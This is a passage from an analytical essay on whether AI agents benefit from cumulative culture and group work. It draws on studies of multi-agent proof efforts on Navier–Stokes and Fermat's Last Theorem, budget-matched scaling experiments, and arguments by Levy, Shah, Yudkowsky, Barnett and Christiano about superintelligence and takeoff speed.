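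The comparison may somewhat overstate the benefit of learning across generations, because some of it could come from choosing among several learners. Cook and colleagues picked the best member of each generation for the next to learn from, and when they equalized experience, they counted the length of training but not the number of members.

An experiment with people gave a different result. In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) arranged 80 people in ten chains of eight. Each person played ten simple video games without being told the rules, with only two lives in each. Afterwards they could edit the message they had received from the previous player and pass it on. They earned a bonus if the next player did well.

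The first players completed almost 20 levels across the ten games, and each later generation completed about 1.5 more than the one before. Later generations also needed fewer key presses per level. The typical message grew from two sentences to six, and the most successful players rewrote it the most. Because the message was passed on even when a player did badly, the chain could recover quickly. In some cases a player failed the first level of a game that their predecessor had finished, and the next player finished the game.

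Tessler and colleagues then compared the chains with people who had played the same games alone with unlimited lives. In most games, the average chain and the average lone player reached the same level after about the same number of lives. Games that were slow to learn for one group were also slow for the other (correlation 0.87). The chains were at a disadvantage because each new player had to start again from the first level, while lone players continued from the last level they had reached. Without this disadvantage, the chains might have done better than the lone players, but nothing suggests an advantage as large as the one Cook and colleagues found.

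The studies probably reached different results because their lone learners differed. Cook and colleagues attribute their result to "primacy bias", a neural network's tendency to rely too much on what it learned first and stop improving too early. A new generation starts without those habits and can still see what worked. Dalmaijer's simulated pigeons benefited from inexperienced partners for the same reason. The people playing alone in the other study apparently kept learning until their lives ran out, so replacing them with someone new brought no clear benefit. In that study, the written message mainly made up for each player having only two lives.

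Cook and colleagues tested this explanation by resetting the last two layers of a lone agent's network during training, which erased some of its habits. The agent improved, so a single learner that can forget selectively can get some of the benefit of a new generation. But agents that combined resetting with learning from predecessors did better than those that used either method alone.

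## AI agents working in groups

Cook and colleagues used small networks and toy tasks to compare a single learner with several generations. By 2026 developers were running much more capable systems in groups of dozens or thousands, on problems that people badly wanted solved. An AI agent is a language model working in a loop. It takes an action, such as running a program, reads the result and decides what to do next. It can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The agent loses anything outside the window unless it has written that information down and reads it again.

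Copies of an AI agent are easy to make, so developers have good reason to use many of them on a hard problem. Some results are impressive, but a group's success doesn't show that a single agent with the same resources would have failed.

### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether the speed of a smooth three-dimensional flow can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A group of about 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model found the proof in 88 hours.

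OpenAI sorted its agents into groups whose members could message one another, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The official problem has four versions. Proving A or B would show that flows stay smooth, and proving C or D would show that they can break down. OpenAI gave the two pairs to separate groups, so some agents were trying to prove what others were trying to refute.

The staff also set the agents an easier problem about the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's viscosity. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to show that these equations can break down with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution to start from. It encouraged different groups to try different approaches, and later used its coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful findings from each group and put them into new prompts.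 The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance.

This is much like Derex and Boyd's virus game, in which people did better in separate pairs that occasionally exchanged members than in groups where everyone saw everything. But OpenAI doesn't describe trying one fully connected group or a single agent, so we can't tell how much the structure contributed to its success.

The agents that worked on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 1,600 years of continuous speech by the conversion Griffiths used for GPT-3. They sent only one message for every 48,000 tokens, so unless the messages were very long, most of what the agents wrote was their own working. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort cost millions of dollars. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s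 $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls the agents autonomous but says they worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. That seems accurate, since people chose the problems, decided when to concentrate on one of them, and arranged the exchange between groups.

### Fermat's Last Theorem, line by line

In an Anthropic project of August 2026, dozens of agents running a Claude model rewrote Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, including the many steps that mathematicians leave out. Wiles's proof was 129 pages long. The agents' version took 11 days and ran to 13 million lines of code, far more than any one agent could process at once.

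Their first attempts failed. According to Anthropic, the agents made some early progress but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) adds that they duplicated one another's work. DAPLab is the Columbia University laboratory whose researchers helped build Prove2Me, the platform that rescued the project. DAPLab (2026) describes its central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. Work on the platform went roughly as follows:

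1. An agent posts a statement that the proof will need, or splits an existing statement into smaller ones.
2. Other agents usually check that the statement is true as written.
3. An agent asks the platform which unproved statements are ready to work on, and tries to prove one of them.
4. If Lean accepts the proof, the theorem stays on the platform with a description in ordinary language, so that any agent can find it and use it.

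Excerpts from the agents' reasoning in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* show how this helped. On the last day, one agent found an argument for a false lemma and so approved it. Another agent calculated a specific case and found a counterexample before anyone had built on the lemma. The day before, an agent had taken just over two hours to finish a step that the team expected to take weeks, mainly because one of its earlier proofs already contained the hard part in another form. These are small examples of the ratchet that Mesoudi and Thornton describe, with a computer determining which changes count as improvements.

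The people involved wrote no mathematics apart from the one-line statement of the goal, though they occasionally set priorities, with instructions such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". But the agents relied heavily on earlier human work. They followed a published simplification of Wiles's argument, adapted 106 files from two other human projects, and built on Mathlib, a large library of proofs that people had written in Lean.

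*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run with 1,000 agents and neither Prove2Me nor a researcher to direct the work. One agent led, and the other 999 took tasks from it. They claimed tasks, left notes and recorded finished work in a shared database, and kept their proofs in shared files. This team finished in 28.7 hours, wrote a third as many tokens as the first team, and produced a proof a seventh as long.

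The larger number of agents accounts for only part of the savings. The second team also benefited from what it inherited: a newer model, a list of 60 statements to prove, and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. The failed attempts are better evidence about exchange, because they also used several agents, but those agents had no reliable record of what the others had done.

Some successes seem to have needed much less organisation. In October 2026, Retraction Watch reported, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so people didn't have to steer it through every problem as they had with Navier–Stokes. But one prompt can start a whole group of agents. Y Combinator's *Agents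 in Games* (2026) mentions thousand-agent swarms that had recently solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, presumably these ones. If that description is right, the agents still worked in groups, and the manuscripts are evidence that they can organise themselves.

### Whose idea was it?

The Navier–Stokes proof also started a dispute about credit. The official problem allows an outside force to act on the fluid, but most experts leave the force out because they assume it makes no difference. According to Scientific American, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa realised that this force might be enough to make the equations break down. About a year before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, and Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic, took up their approach. They used language models throughout, and on 15 August they proved that the Euler equations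 can break down when a force acts on the fluid.

According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI heard about this progress and used the same method to solve the full problem. The choice of method is a reason to take the allegation seriously, since so few people had thought the force worth studying. OpenAI agrees that it began work on 1 September after hearing a rumour, which it later connected with Buckmaster and Alpöge. But it says that its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's unpublished work, and that nobody looked at their user data.

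Two further facts favour OpenAI. Versions C and D of the official problem include the force, so agents told to work on those versions would have come across it without a hint. OpenAI's agents also solved the Euler problem without using a force, so their result differed from the one Buckmaster and Alpöge had proved.

But the pair had also used OpenAI's products. OpenAI considers it unlikely that anonymised data from their use helped improve its models, but wrote that it could not rule this out. According to Live Science, OpenAI also said that Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the model. Buckmaster and Alpöge went further in November, as the mathematician Terence Tao reported, releasing a proof, made with extensive help from AI, that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down with no outside force.

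Even if OpenAI is right about everything, its agents had earlier human work to draw on. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach was already in circulation, and the agents ran on a model trained on human text and could read a copy of the internet. The rumour also mattered, although it contained no mathematics, because hearing that someone has solved a problem of this kind is a good reason to spend millions of dollars on it.

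The agents' messages might show whether anyone passed them an idea during those 88 hours, but not what the model had learned in training. To find out whether a model could have thought of the approach by itself, someone would have to train a comparable model only on text written before Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work and then give it the problem. Without that experiment, the proof is evidence that machines can take an idea much further than its inventors did, but much weaker evidence that they could have succeeded without learning the idea from people.

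### The same budget, split more ways

To test whether working in a group helps, researchers have to give the group the same total amount of computing as a single agent. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) describes how a developer with a fixed budget can either "scale up" by letting one agent think for longer or "scale out" by dividing the budget among several agents.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, as single agents and in four kinds of group. In one kind of group, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers. In the others, they worked under a coordinator, debated as equals, or did both. A single agent could take as many steps as a whole group. The table compares the scores of the worst and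 best kinds of group with a single agent's.

| Task | Worst group | Best group |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% | +9% |
| Office work | −11% | +6% |
| Operating a computer by typed commands | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing faults in software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

The results depended mostly on whether the task had parts that agents could do at the same time. In the financial task, one agent could read regulatory filings while another searched the news. A single agent had to do these in turn and ran out of steps before it had searched widely enough. In Minecraft, an agent that needed a stone wall could look up the recipe, move the stone into place and make the wall in three steps. A group with a coordinator used up its budget on messages. It assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to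 check the inventory, although the recipe took only a moment to find and every agent could already see the inventory.

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to make things worse once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. This fits the dependency view, since a more able agent needs less help. But the threshold isn't strict. Single agents scored 63% on the office tasks, yet agents that debated as equals did slightly better. The researchers' statistical model explains only a little over a third of the variation in performance, and the two programming benchmarks used just 20 problems per configuration.

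Kim and colleagues report that agents working separately amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for agents with a coordinator. These numbers measure the extra computation that coordination failures caused. The share of tasks that failed rose much less, to between 1.1 and 1.3 times that of a single agent.

Other researchers have measured computing by the number of tokens an agent can use for thinking. Tran and Kiela compared single agents with debating agents on questions that required several facts. Debate helped mainly when the agents had too few tokens to finish reasoning. According to the summary in *PACE* (2026), debate was ahead by about 8 percentage points with 100 tokens, though both sides often ran out partway through. The single agent was ahead by about 1 point with 500 tokens, and by 2 or 3 with 1,000 to 10,000.

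Adding copies of a single model can also make a group perform worse. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that performance typically rose as agents were added, peaked and then fell, while the number of tokens grew with the square of the number of agents. In formal logic and abstract algebra, extra agents lowered performance from the start. One model's accuracy dropped by about 27% when the number of agents went from one to eight, because agents that repeat or contradict one another disrupt long chains of reasoning.

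Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. If 100 agents all misread a question in the same way, voting won't help. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate how many of a group's members provide independent evidence. Its title refers to an old finding that people pulling a rope together each pull less hard than they would alone. When a quantity called β is close to zero, the group has reached a ceiling, and adding more agents of the same kind won't help. Henrich's equation has no such ceiling because it treats each learner's result as a separate random draw.

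*AIRA_2* (2026) presents a formula for how well a team of AI research agents does, given the number of agents, N, and the time they have, t:

P = 100 · g / (g + 1), where g = α · log(γt + 1) · log(βN + 1)

Here P is the score out of 100, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data (this β is unrelated to the one above). As in Henrich's equation, each doubling of a large group adds about the same amount, here to g. But the researchers chose a formula with diminishing returns before fitting it, so they didn't discover from the fit that returns diminish. The formula also implies that a large enough team could get a perfect score however little time it had. The Minecraft results show that this can't hold for every task, because agents can't build a wall before they have moved the stone.

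### Shared memory and skill libraries

An agent's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so nothing it learns changes the model. Kulveit made this complaint about GPT-4. Developers get around this by keeping records outside the model. A shared memory file holds notes that agents write for other agents to read later, such as a warning that a certain approach has failed. A skill library holds tools that agents can use directly, usually short programs or written procedures, with descriptions that help agents find the right one. Prove2Me did both jobs by tracking the project and storing thousands of theorems that agents could reuse.

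A good memory of earlier work can partly make up for a small team. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) tested teams of one, three, five and seven agents that carried a memory from one research task to the next. Larger teams generally did better, but with one model a team of three beat a team of five, and with another a team of five overtook a team of seven after about the fifth task. The study used only 16 tasks, so the exact order of the teams may be partly due to chance.

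Programmers already had a suitable medium in Git, a system that records every change to a set of files and who made it. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes 16 agents that worked on the same files without active human intervention. For about $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) compares older and newer swarms that each built a database program from scratch. It reports that better coordination gave similar quality at a fraction of the cost, though Lin works for Cursor, which sells such tools. *Agora* (2026) uses Git as the public memory of a community of research agents and adds ways to credit contributions, verify them and direct attention to them, much of which human scientists leave to journals.

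The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem were copies of one model working towards one goal, so the records on their platform could naturally be described as a single large system's notes rather than as culture. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives some support to this view. It reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with a clear request and a clear answer, but stumble when they have to deal with long-lived peers that have their own goals, as people have always had to do.

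But a notebook can't find flaws in what its owner writes, whereas one agent found the flaw in another's false lemma. The agents also relied on thousands of theorems they had not proved themselves, much as the owner of a steel knife relies on metallurgists. Whether copies of a mind count as separate agents is partly a matter of definition, but how differently they work is a matter of fact, and in this case one agent calculated where the other had argued.

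### Agents that meet in public

The best candidates for culture among machines are places where different people's agents interact. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, an open platform where agents work on unsolved mathematical problems. Each problem has an automatic checker, a public ranking of the best solutions, and a forum where agents can ask questions and share findings. By May 2026, agents there had found 11 results better than any previous solution by a person or machine.

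Henrich's model assumes that learners can tell whose work is best, and the ranking gives agents a reliable way to do so. The 11 records are evidence that work can accumulate among agents that no single developer controls. It is unclear how much the forum contributed, since an agent working alone with the checker might have found some of them.

Exchange did not have this effect in a Minecraft experiment that the investment firm Y Combinator ran with the company Olam Labs. They put 50 agents into the game for three hours, let them send one another private messages and keep shared files, and told them to "Build a thriving civilization." The agents cut down almost every tree within reach in the first 90 seconds. Ada, the agent listed first in the directory, became the leader, wrote a plan for the colony and approved requests. The agents drew up rules, issued permits and kept a ledger of rations,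 but they spent the run in crowded shelters sharing out scarce food.

The colony's agents communicated enough, sending about 5,900 messages, or nearly 40 per agent per hour. If about 10,000 agents sent all the Navier–Stokes messages, they averaged only about three each per hour. The comparison is rough because the two groups ran on different models and had very different tasks. Despite all these messages, the colony had no quick way to find out whether a new rule left it better off, and it had only three hours to learn.

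Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues wrote in 2023 that multi-agent systems still failed at "compounding innovation", in which each innovation creates openings for the next. Agents have since done this in mathematics. In the Fermat project, thousands of theorems depended on others that agents had proved days or hours earlier. But people chose the goal, and the proof checker Lean rejected every false step. There is much less evidence of compounding in fields that lack a comparable way to check each step.

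### Small windows and cheap copies

If groups are useful mainly because each agent can take in so little, the need for them should shrink as agents improve. Anthropic provides evidence for this explanation from its own research system, in which one agent divides a question among several others. On a test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the differences in performance. Anthropic concludes that such systems work mainly because they "help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". In this case, the extra agents are a way around the limit on a single agent's context window.

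Agents make better use of additional tokens when they share what they produce. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes agents that write programs and prove them correct. The paper compares giving one system more model calls with starting a second, independent copy. For an agent that worked step by step, starting a new copy became the better choice after about 22 calls. For a system that divided the problem among agents and shared their results, this happened only after about 1,200 calls, more than fifty times as many.

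A single agent could in principle do all of this by itself if it kept good notes and regularly started again. It would mainly need time. If 1,000 agents worked for 28.7 hours on the second Fermat proof, one agent at the same speed would have needed about three years, assuming none of their work was wasted. The same calculation gives about a hundred years for Navier–Stokes. An agent 10,000 times faster could do that work in 88 hours, but it would have to pursue opposite conclusions and rival approaches as stubbornly as separate groups did.

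## Whether a superintelligent agent would need culture

No AI system is yet much better than the best people at nearly every intellectual task, so nobody can test directly whether such a system would need culture. It could start with most of the culture people have accumulated, because developers already train their models on it. Whether it would also need live exchange with others is an open question. Bakshi thinks general intelligence depends on cultural transmission, but grants that saying an agent must take part in transmission is a stronger claim, and harder to establish, than saying it needs the products of transmission.

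### Levy's case for need

Levy, a philosopher, defends something close to the stronger claim. He distinguishes intelligence, the problem-solving ability that a clever brain provides, from intellectual power, which is what an agent can actually work out and achieve. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People owe their intellectual power mainly to cumulative culture, and only partly to their intelligence.
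2. An AI with great intelligence but no culture may therefore have a limited reach.
3. AIs could develop a culture, but shared reasoning works best among reasoners who differ.
4. People are a ready-made source of such differences.
5. AIs therefore have a reason to keep people alive and flourishing.

Levy supports the first premise with the explorers who starved and with experiments in which children copied too faithfully. In one, an adult pulled sweets closer with a rake, holding it tines down so that many sweets slipped through the gaps. Chimpanzees turned the rake over and used the flat side, but children tended to copy the adult. Levy thinks the chimpanzees acted more intelligently in an important respect, and that humans evolved such a strong tendency to copy because copying usually works better than reasoning. It plausibly does for a child faced with practices it can't figure out, such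 as the long processing of bitter manioc. An agent that could tell which steps mattered would have less reason to copy the others.

The second premise does not follow from the first, as Levy admits. Machines might outcompete people without culture, just as people can outcompete birds without flying. He argues that most of us expect a more intelligent machine to be more powerful because we think intelligence explains our own success. He calls this the "Martian" intuition, after the film *The Martian*, whose stranded hero survives by scientific ingenuity. If the intuition is wrong, we lose that reason for the expectation, but Yudkowsky has others, including the speed of computers and the ease of copying a program.

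Levy also gives two reasons why even a very powerful reasoner might do badly alone. One is that it would still need heuristics, or rules of thumb for simplifying a problem. Some heuristics only save time, and faster processors would make them unnecessary. Others are needed because almost anything could be relevant to almost anything else. Someone choosing a restaurant could consider the price, the food, the distance, the weather, the phase of the moon, and so on without end. Levy is right that an agent would need rules about what to ignore, however much computing power it had, but it needn't learn them from anyone else. AlphaGo Zero could examine only a tiny fraction of the possible continuations of a game, and it learned which moves to ignore by playing against itself.

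The other reason is that some biases help when people reason together. A scientist who favours one theory looks hard for evidence that supports it and for flaws in its rivals, while a colleague who favours a rival theory does the opposite. Neither is a good judge of their own theory, but together they may examine both theories more thoroughly than two impartial people would. Removing this bias from an AI might therefore remove something useful.

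However, a single system may be able to argue both sides. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) reports that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 simulate debates between different points of view. Rewarding base models only for correct answers made these debates more common, and encouraging the debates improved accuracy on hard problems. Evans and his coauthors conclude that reasoning is social even within one mind, and that the way to more powerful AI is through richer societies of people and machines instead of "a single colossal oracle".

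But if disagreement is what helps, their finding suggests that one model can produce at least some of it alone. Every voice in such a debate comes from the same network, though, so they may all share a blind spot that an outsider would notice.

Levy's conclusion about people depends on blind spots of this kind. He accepts that AIs could build a culture, perhaps a better one than ours, for instance by simulating many cultural variants and adopting the most successful. But groups of like-minded reasoners tend to become more extreme in what they already believe. AIs would therefore benefit from people who think differently, and those people would need to be well enough off to investigate questions the AIs care about. People could keep up partly by adopting the AIs' innovations.

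Levy's argument gives people little security. Their disagreements would have to be useful to much abler reasoners, and keeping people for variety would have to take fewer resources than building AIs that think differently. Levy concedes that AIs might simulate diversity and get more from it than from the real thing, that they might not need culture at all, and that their cultural progress might do people more harm than good. Even if his argument succeeds, it gives AIs a reason to keep only enough people for variety, which could be far fewer than everyone alive. People may also have less variety to offer if they come to rely on the same few AI systems for ideas.

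Levy also imagines an AI that absorbs all of human culture from books and journals and then does without further cultural development. He thinks this would be enough only if the world stopped changing, because otherwise the AI's knowledge would go out of date. But the new knowledge that a changing world requires need not come from others. In Rogers's model, individual learners keep track of a changing environment, and copiers depend on them.

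### Limits that machines may not share

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argues that the need for social learning comes from limits that AI lacks. He was commenting on the Cultural Brain Hypothesis, in which the burden of a brain grows faster than its size. His argument has three steps:

1. In that model, social learning is worthwhile because large brains are disproportionately costly and lives are short.
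2. The cost of an AI grows only in proportion to its size, and an AI need not age or die.
3. Beyond what people already know, it is therefore better to put all the learning into one AI than to have many that learn from one another.

Suppose, for illustration, that each discovery takes up one unit of brain, and a brain of size n needs n² units of resources. A single brain that makes 1,000 discoveries needs 1,000,000 units of resources. A thousand brains that make one discovery each, and have one more unit of brain for learning from the others, need 4 each, or 4,000 in total. But if a brain of size n needs only n units of resources, the single brain needs 1,000 and the thousand social learners need 2,000, so social learning only increases the total.

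When someone suggested that a hardware shortage would make social learning more valuable to AI, Shah replied that a shortage raises the price of every unit equally and so doesn't change which arrangement is cheaper. That is correct if costs are proportional to size, but they may not be for very large systems. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, warns that as models grow, computers may spend more time moving data between chips than calculating. Past some size, one large mind could then cost more than several smaller ones that communicate less.

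The example also overstates the advantage of social learning, because one extra unit gives each brain access to everything the others have discovered. In the original simulation, an animal needs a brain large enough to hold everything it knows, whether it learned it alone or from others.

Shah does expect AI to use social learning in practice, to take advantage of the knowledge people have already accumulated. He thinks learning from people can take an AI only to about human level, after which it has to make its own discoveries. This may be too pessimistic, since an AI that had learned what every specialist knows would already know far more than any one person. In his view, then, a superintelligent agent would need inherited knowledge but could do without live exchange with others.

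### Better minds or more of them

Yudkowsky is also sceptical about the value of adding minds. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he ranks ways to use computing power as "quantity < (size, speed) < quality", meaning that more minds are less valuable than bigger or faster ones, and better-designed minds are the most valuable.

He puts design first because no number of chimpanzees could match one person's intellectual work. On size, he guesses that ten times as many researchers with brains a fifth the size would bring no net gain on most intellectual problems. He admits this involves "considerable handwaving".

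Yudkowsky's argument about speed is more rigorous. A processor 1,000 times as fast as others can do the work of 1,000 of them by switching among their tasks. The 1,000 slower processors can't always match the fast one, because in some calculations each step depends on the result of the one before. Yudkowsky estimates that if people had talked continuously for 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, the longest conversation would contain about a trillion remarks. An ordinary processor from 2013 could carry out a hundred times as many sequential operations in a day. An operation is far simpler than a remark, but the comparison gives some idea of how long a chain of reasoning a computer could complete.

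This argument shows that a thousand workers could share one fast processor, but not that the thousand workers are unnecessary. Speed is also hard to buy. Yudkowsky noted that the speed at which a processor carries out steps in sequence had barely increased since 2004. More money mostly buys a developer more processors working in parallel, which can run bigger models or more copies.

Yudkowsky's best-known example of one good mind beating many is a chess game. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a World Team that chose its moves by majority vote. More than 50,000 people took part, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, and another master advised it. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky estimates that Kasparov's brain had about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, and that the World Team had about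 10¹⁸ in total.

Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's online discussions, while the team had no access to his thinking. Yudkowsky says this weakens the evidence substantially. He also says that the team played far better than its strongest members could have alone. *Superminds Test* (2026), a paper on societies of AI agents, counts a group as collectively intelligent if it outperforms its best member working alone, and the team would meet that definition. So the vote and the discussion helped, although not enough to beat Kasparov.

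The result is also weak evidence about groups of AIs, for a reason Yudkowsky himself gives. The World Team could not copy its best player's skill into everyone else, or give a half-finished analysis to a hundred people to each explore a variation. AIs might be able to do both. If groups of people perform poorly because people can't copy skills, extra minds should help AIs more than they help us.

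Similarly, he thinks the huge growth in the number of scientists has done little to speed up progress, probably because of flaws in how people organise research. He doubts that these flaws would affect "a single AI scaling onto more hardware". But an AI might scale by running more copies of itself, and it would then not obviously be a single mind.

### What would hold one mind back

Even a perfectly designed mind would have to wait for experiments. Yudkowsky remarks that astronomers who thought twice as fast would still have to wait for a telescope. He thinks most fields are less constrained, because most laboratories close overnight so that researchers can sleep, which suggests that human thinking limits them. But as thinking got faster, more fields would be held up by waiting, as astronomy is. Genewein and colleagues point out that chemical reactions take time, and that nobody can simulate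 the weather or a new organism precisely for long.

This limit affects a society as much as a lone agent, however. A thousand colleagues can run more experiments at once, but so can one agent with enough laboratories, and neither can make a reaction finish sooner. Slow experiments are mainly a reason to inherit the results that others already have. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that self-improvement can't give an agent a much broader understanding of the world than its data allow. It concludes that intelligence is more likely to grow through networks of people and machines that make up for one another's limitations. The first claim is reasonable, but an agent could collect new data with its own instruments.

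Communication is a problem within a mind as well as between minds. Yudkowsky calculates that physics would allow a mind to think a million times as fast as a human brain, so that a year of thought would take 31 seconds. At that speed, a light signal would take the equivalent of nearly 19 hours of human thinking time to reach the other side of the Earth. The parts of a mind spread across the planet would have to work separately for long periods and then exchange summaries, much as colleagues do. A mind could avoid this by staying in one place, but it would then have to give up the hardware elsewhere.

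Even with such delays, large AI systems wouldn't be as awkward as large human organisations. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive might almost literally talk to every employee, which would reduce the need for layers of management. A single AI could still coordinate only so much, but probably much more than a person can.

A single line of search can also get stuck. Dalmaijer's lone travellers kept to their first routes, and the fully connected groups in Derex and Boyd's virus game all followed the first good result. An agent that knows this can start again or try several approaches at once, but it may not notice an assumption that all its approaches share.

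Genewein and colleagues discuss one form this might take, an "abstraction barrier" proposed by their coauthor Alexander Lerchner. He suggests that AI systems trained on human concepts may recombine them brilliantly but be unable to form new basic concepts from raw observation. The group thinks a model trained on as much text as today's models, but only on scientific knowledge from before Newton, would be highly unlikely to reason its way to general relativity without concepts such as universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

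They add that a large group of AIs might still become superintelligent even if this barrier kept each one at about human level. A larger group could certainly do more with existing concepts. But copies of one model all start with the same concepts, so it is hard to see how adding copies alone would give them a new one. The barrier is also only a hypothesis. AI systems have already done original work in mathematics, so any barrier probably limits their ability to form new concepts from observing the physical world.

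### Would a need for culture slow down takeoff?

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, thinks the cultural explanation of human success makes a sudden jump in AI less likely. If people became powerful through a simple change in their brains, a simple change to an AI might have an equally dramatic effect. But if their power comes from knowledge built up over tens of thousands of years, a newcomer will find it much harder to overtake them. Barnett believes the great one-time gain came from starting to accumulate culture at all. AI systems can already absorb human culture. He thinks an AI that accumulated knowledge slightly faster than people do would become a valuable part of the human economy, like a brilliant professor who is easy to copy, rather than found a separate civilisation.

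Other participants in the discussion replied that human culture accumulated slowly because people sleep, age, die and can't copy themselves. Genewein and colleagues likewise think it plausible that the cultural evolution of superintelligent AIs would eventually be much faster than ours, because people have to compress what they know into words that others decode. They add that the number of chip researchers took decades to grow 18-fold, whereas a company could probably run 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours by reassigning computers, or within weeks by installing new ones. They note that these researchers might still have to wait for experiments.

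Another reply is that the cultural explanation also includes a jump, since human cultural learning went from a minor advantage to a decisive one in a very short time by evolutionary standards. If a small improvement in cultural learning could do that, crediting culture instead of innate intelligence doesn't make sudden change less likely. Barnett answers that we have already passed this threshold. He may be right, but his conclusion also depends on AIs being only slightly better at accumulating knowledge, and a system that can make a thousand copies of what it has learned might be vastly better.

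Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, has a different reason to expect AI to progress more smoothly than humans did. Richard Ngo quotes and criticises his argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. It runs roughly like this:

1. Evolution was not primarily selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the accumulation of culture. Passing on knowledge helps the group, but it does little for the individual who passes it on.
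2. Simple changes that would have greatly improved these abilities could therefore go unmade for a very long time, and have a sudden effect once they arrived.
3. AI developers select for usefulness all along, so usefulness should improve more steadily.

Ngo doubts the first step. Culture may have been of little use to animals until they had other abilities. If the chance of copying a skill correctly rises from 90% to 95%, the average number of attempts until a copy fails doubles from 10 to 20. The value of culture could therefore rise steeply as a species gets better at copying, even if evolution has been selecting for culture throughout. Ngo put a 40% chance on this kind of explanation being the most important one, 45% on Christiano's, and 15% on cultural skills having been too complex for other animals to evolve. One reader objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others,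 so even if each became possible to copy suddenly, the number of skills in circulation would still grow gradually. Ngo agreed that this was a good point.

He also doubts that developers will avoid evolution's mistake. Researchers neglected neural networks after a critical book, *Perceptrons*, and could again overlook something just as important. He gave a 30% chance that they would continually pursue every simple and powerful change.

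Shah replied that evolution was never selecting for culture, and so had not overlooked it. He gave the hypothetical example of a physicist who learns abstract algebra to help with a physics problem. Earlier practice with mathematics might let the physicist learn the algebra unusually fast, without any sudden progress in physics. He expects AI's usefulness to grow continuously as long as developers keep selecting for it, even if they select no more cleverly than evolution did.

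Language models support Christiano's view in one respect. Developers trained them on human text, and so selected from the beginning for the ability to absorb culture. But developers seem to have been slower to help models add to what they inherit. Models have often lost what they learned from one task to the next, and the agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem made little progress until they had a good shared record. If developers have yet to find a simple way for models to accumulate knowledge, finding one could have the kind of sudden effect Ngo has in mind.

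A need for culture therefore doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff, because AIs might build their culture quickly. It has more bearing on whether one project could pull ahead of everyone else, which depends on whether copies of the project's own AIs can replace outsiders.

### One agent or a thousand copies

Suppose a company wants to design a better battery. It can run one AI agent, the same agent at 1,000 times the speed, or 1,000 copies at the original speed. The table shows how long each option would take on three kinds of work. The figures are invented and assume that the copies lose no time to coordination.

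| Work to be done | One agent | One fast agent | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate ideas, 10 days of thought each | 27 years | 10 days | 10 days |
| 100 steps of reasoning in a fixed order, one day each | 100 days | 2.4 hours | 100 days |
| 100 experiments in a fixed order, one day each | 100 days | 100 days | 100 days |

In the table, the copies never beat the fast agent, as Yudkowsky's argument about processors would predict. They match it only when the work divides into separate parts, and neither has an advantage when every experiment depends on the previous one.

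The copies also share the original's mistakes. If each attempt at the design has an independent 1 in 500 chance of success, 1,000 copies making one attempt each have an 86% chance of producing at least one success. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the original agent holds a false belief that rules out every workable design. The copies would inherit that belief, so the overall chance of success would fall to 43%. Another thousand copies would raise it only to 49%, but an outsider who always noticed and corrected the mistake would restore it to 86%. The fast agent has the same problem. This is the most convincing form of Levy's argument for diversity, although the outsider could be a different AI instead of a person.

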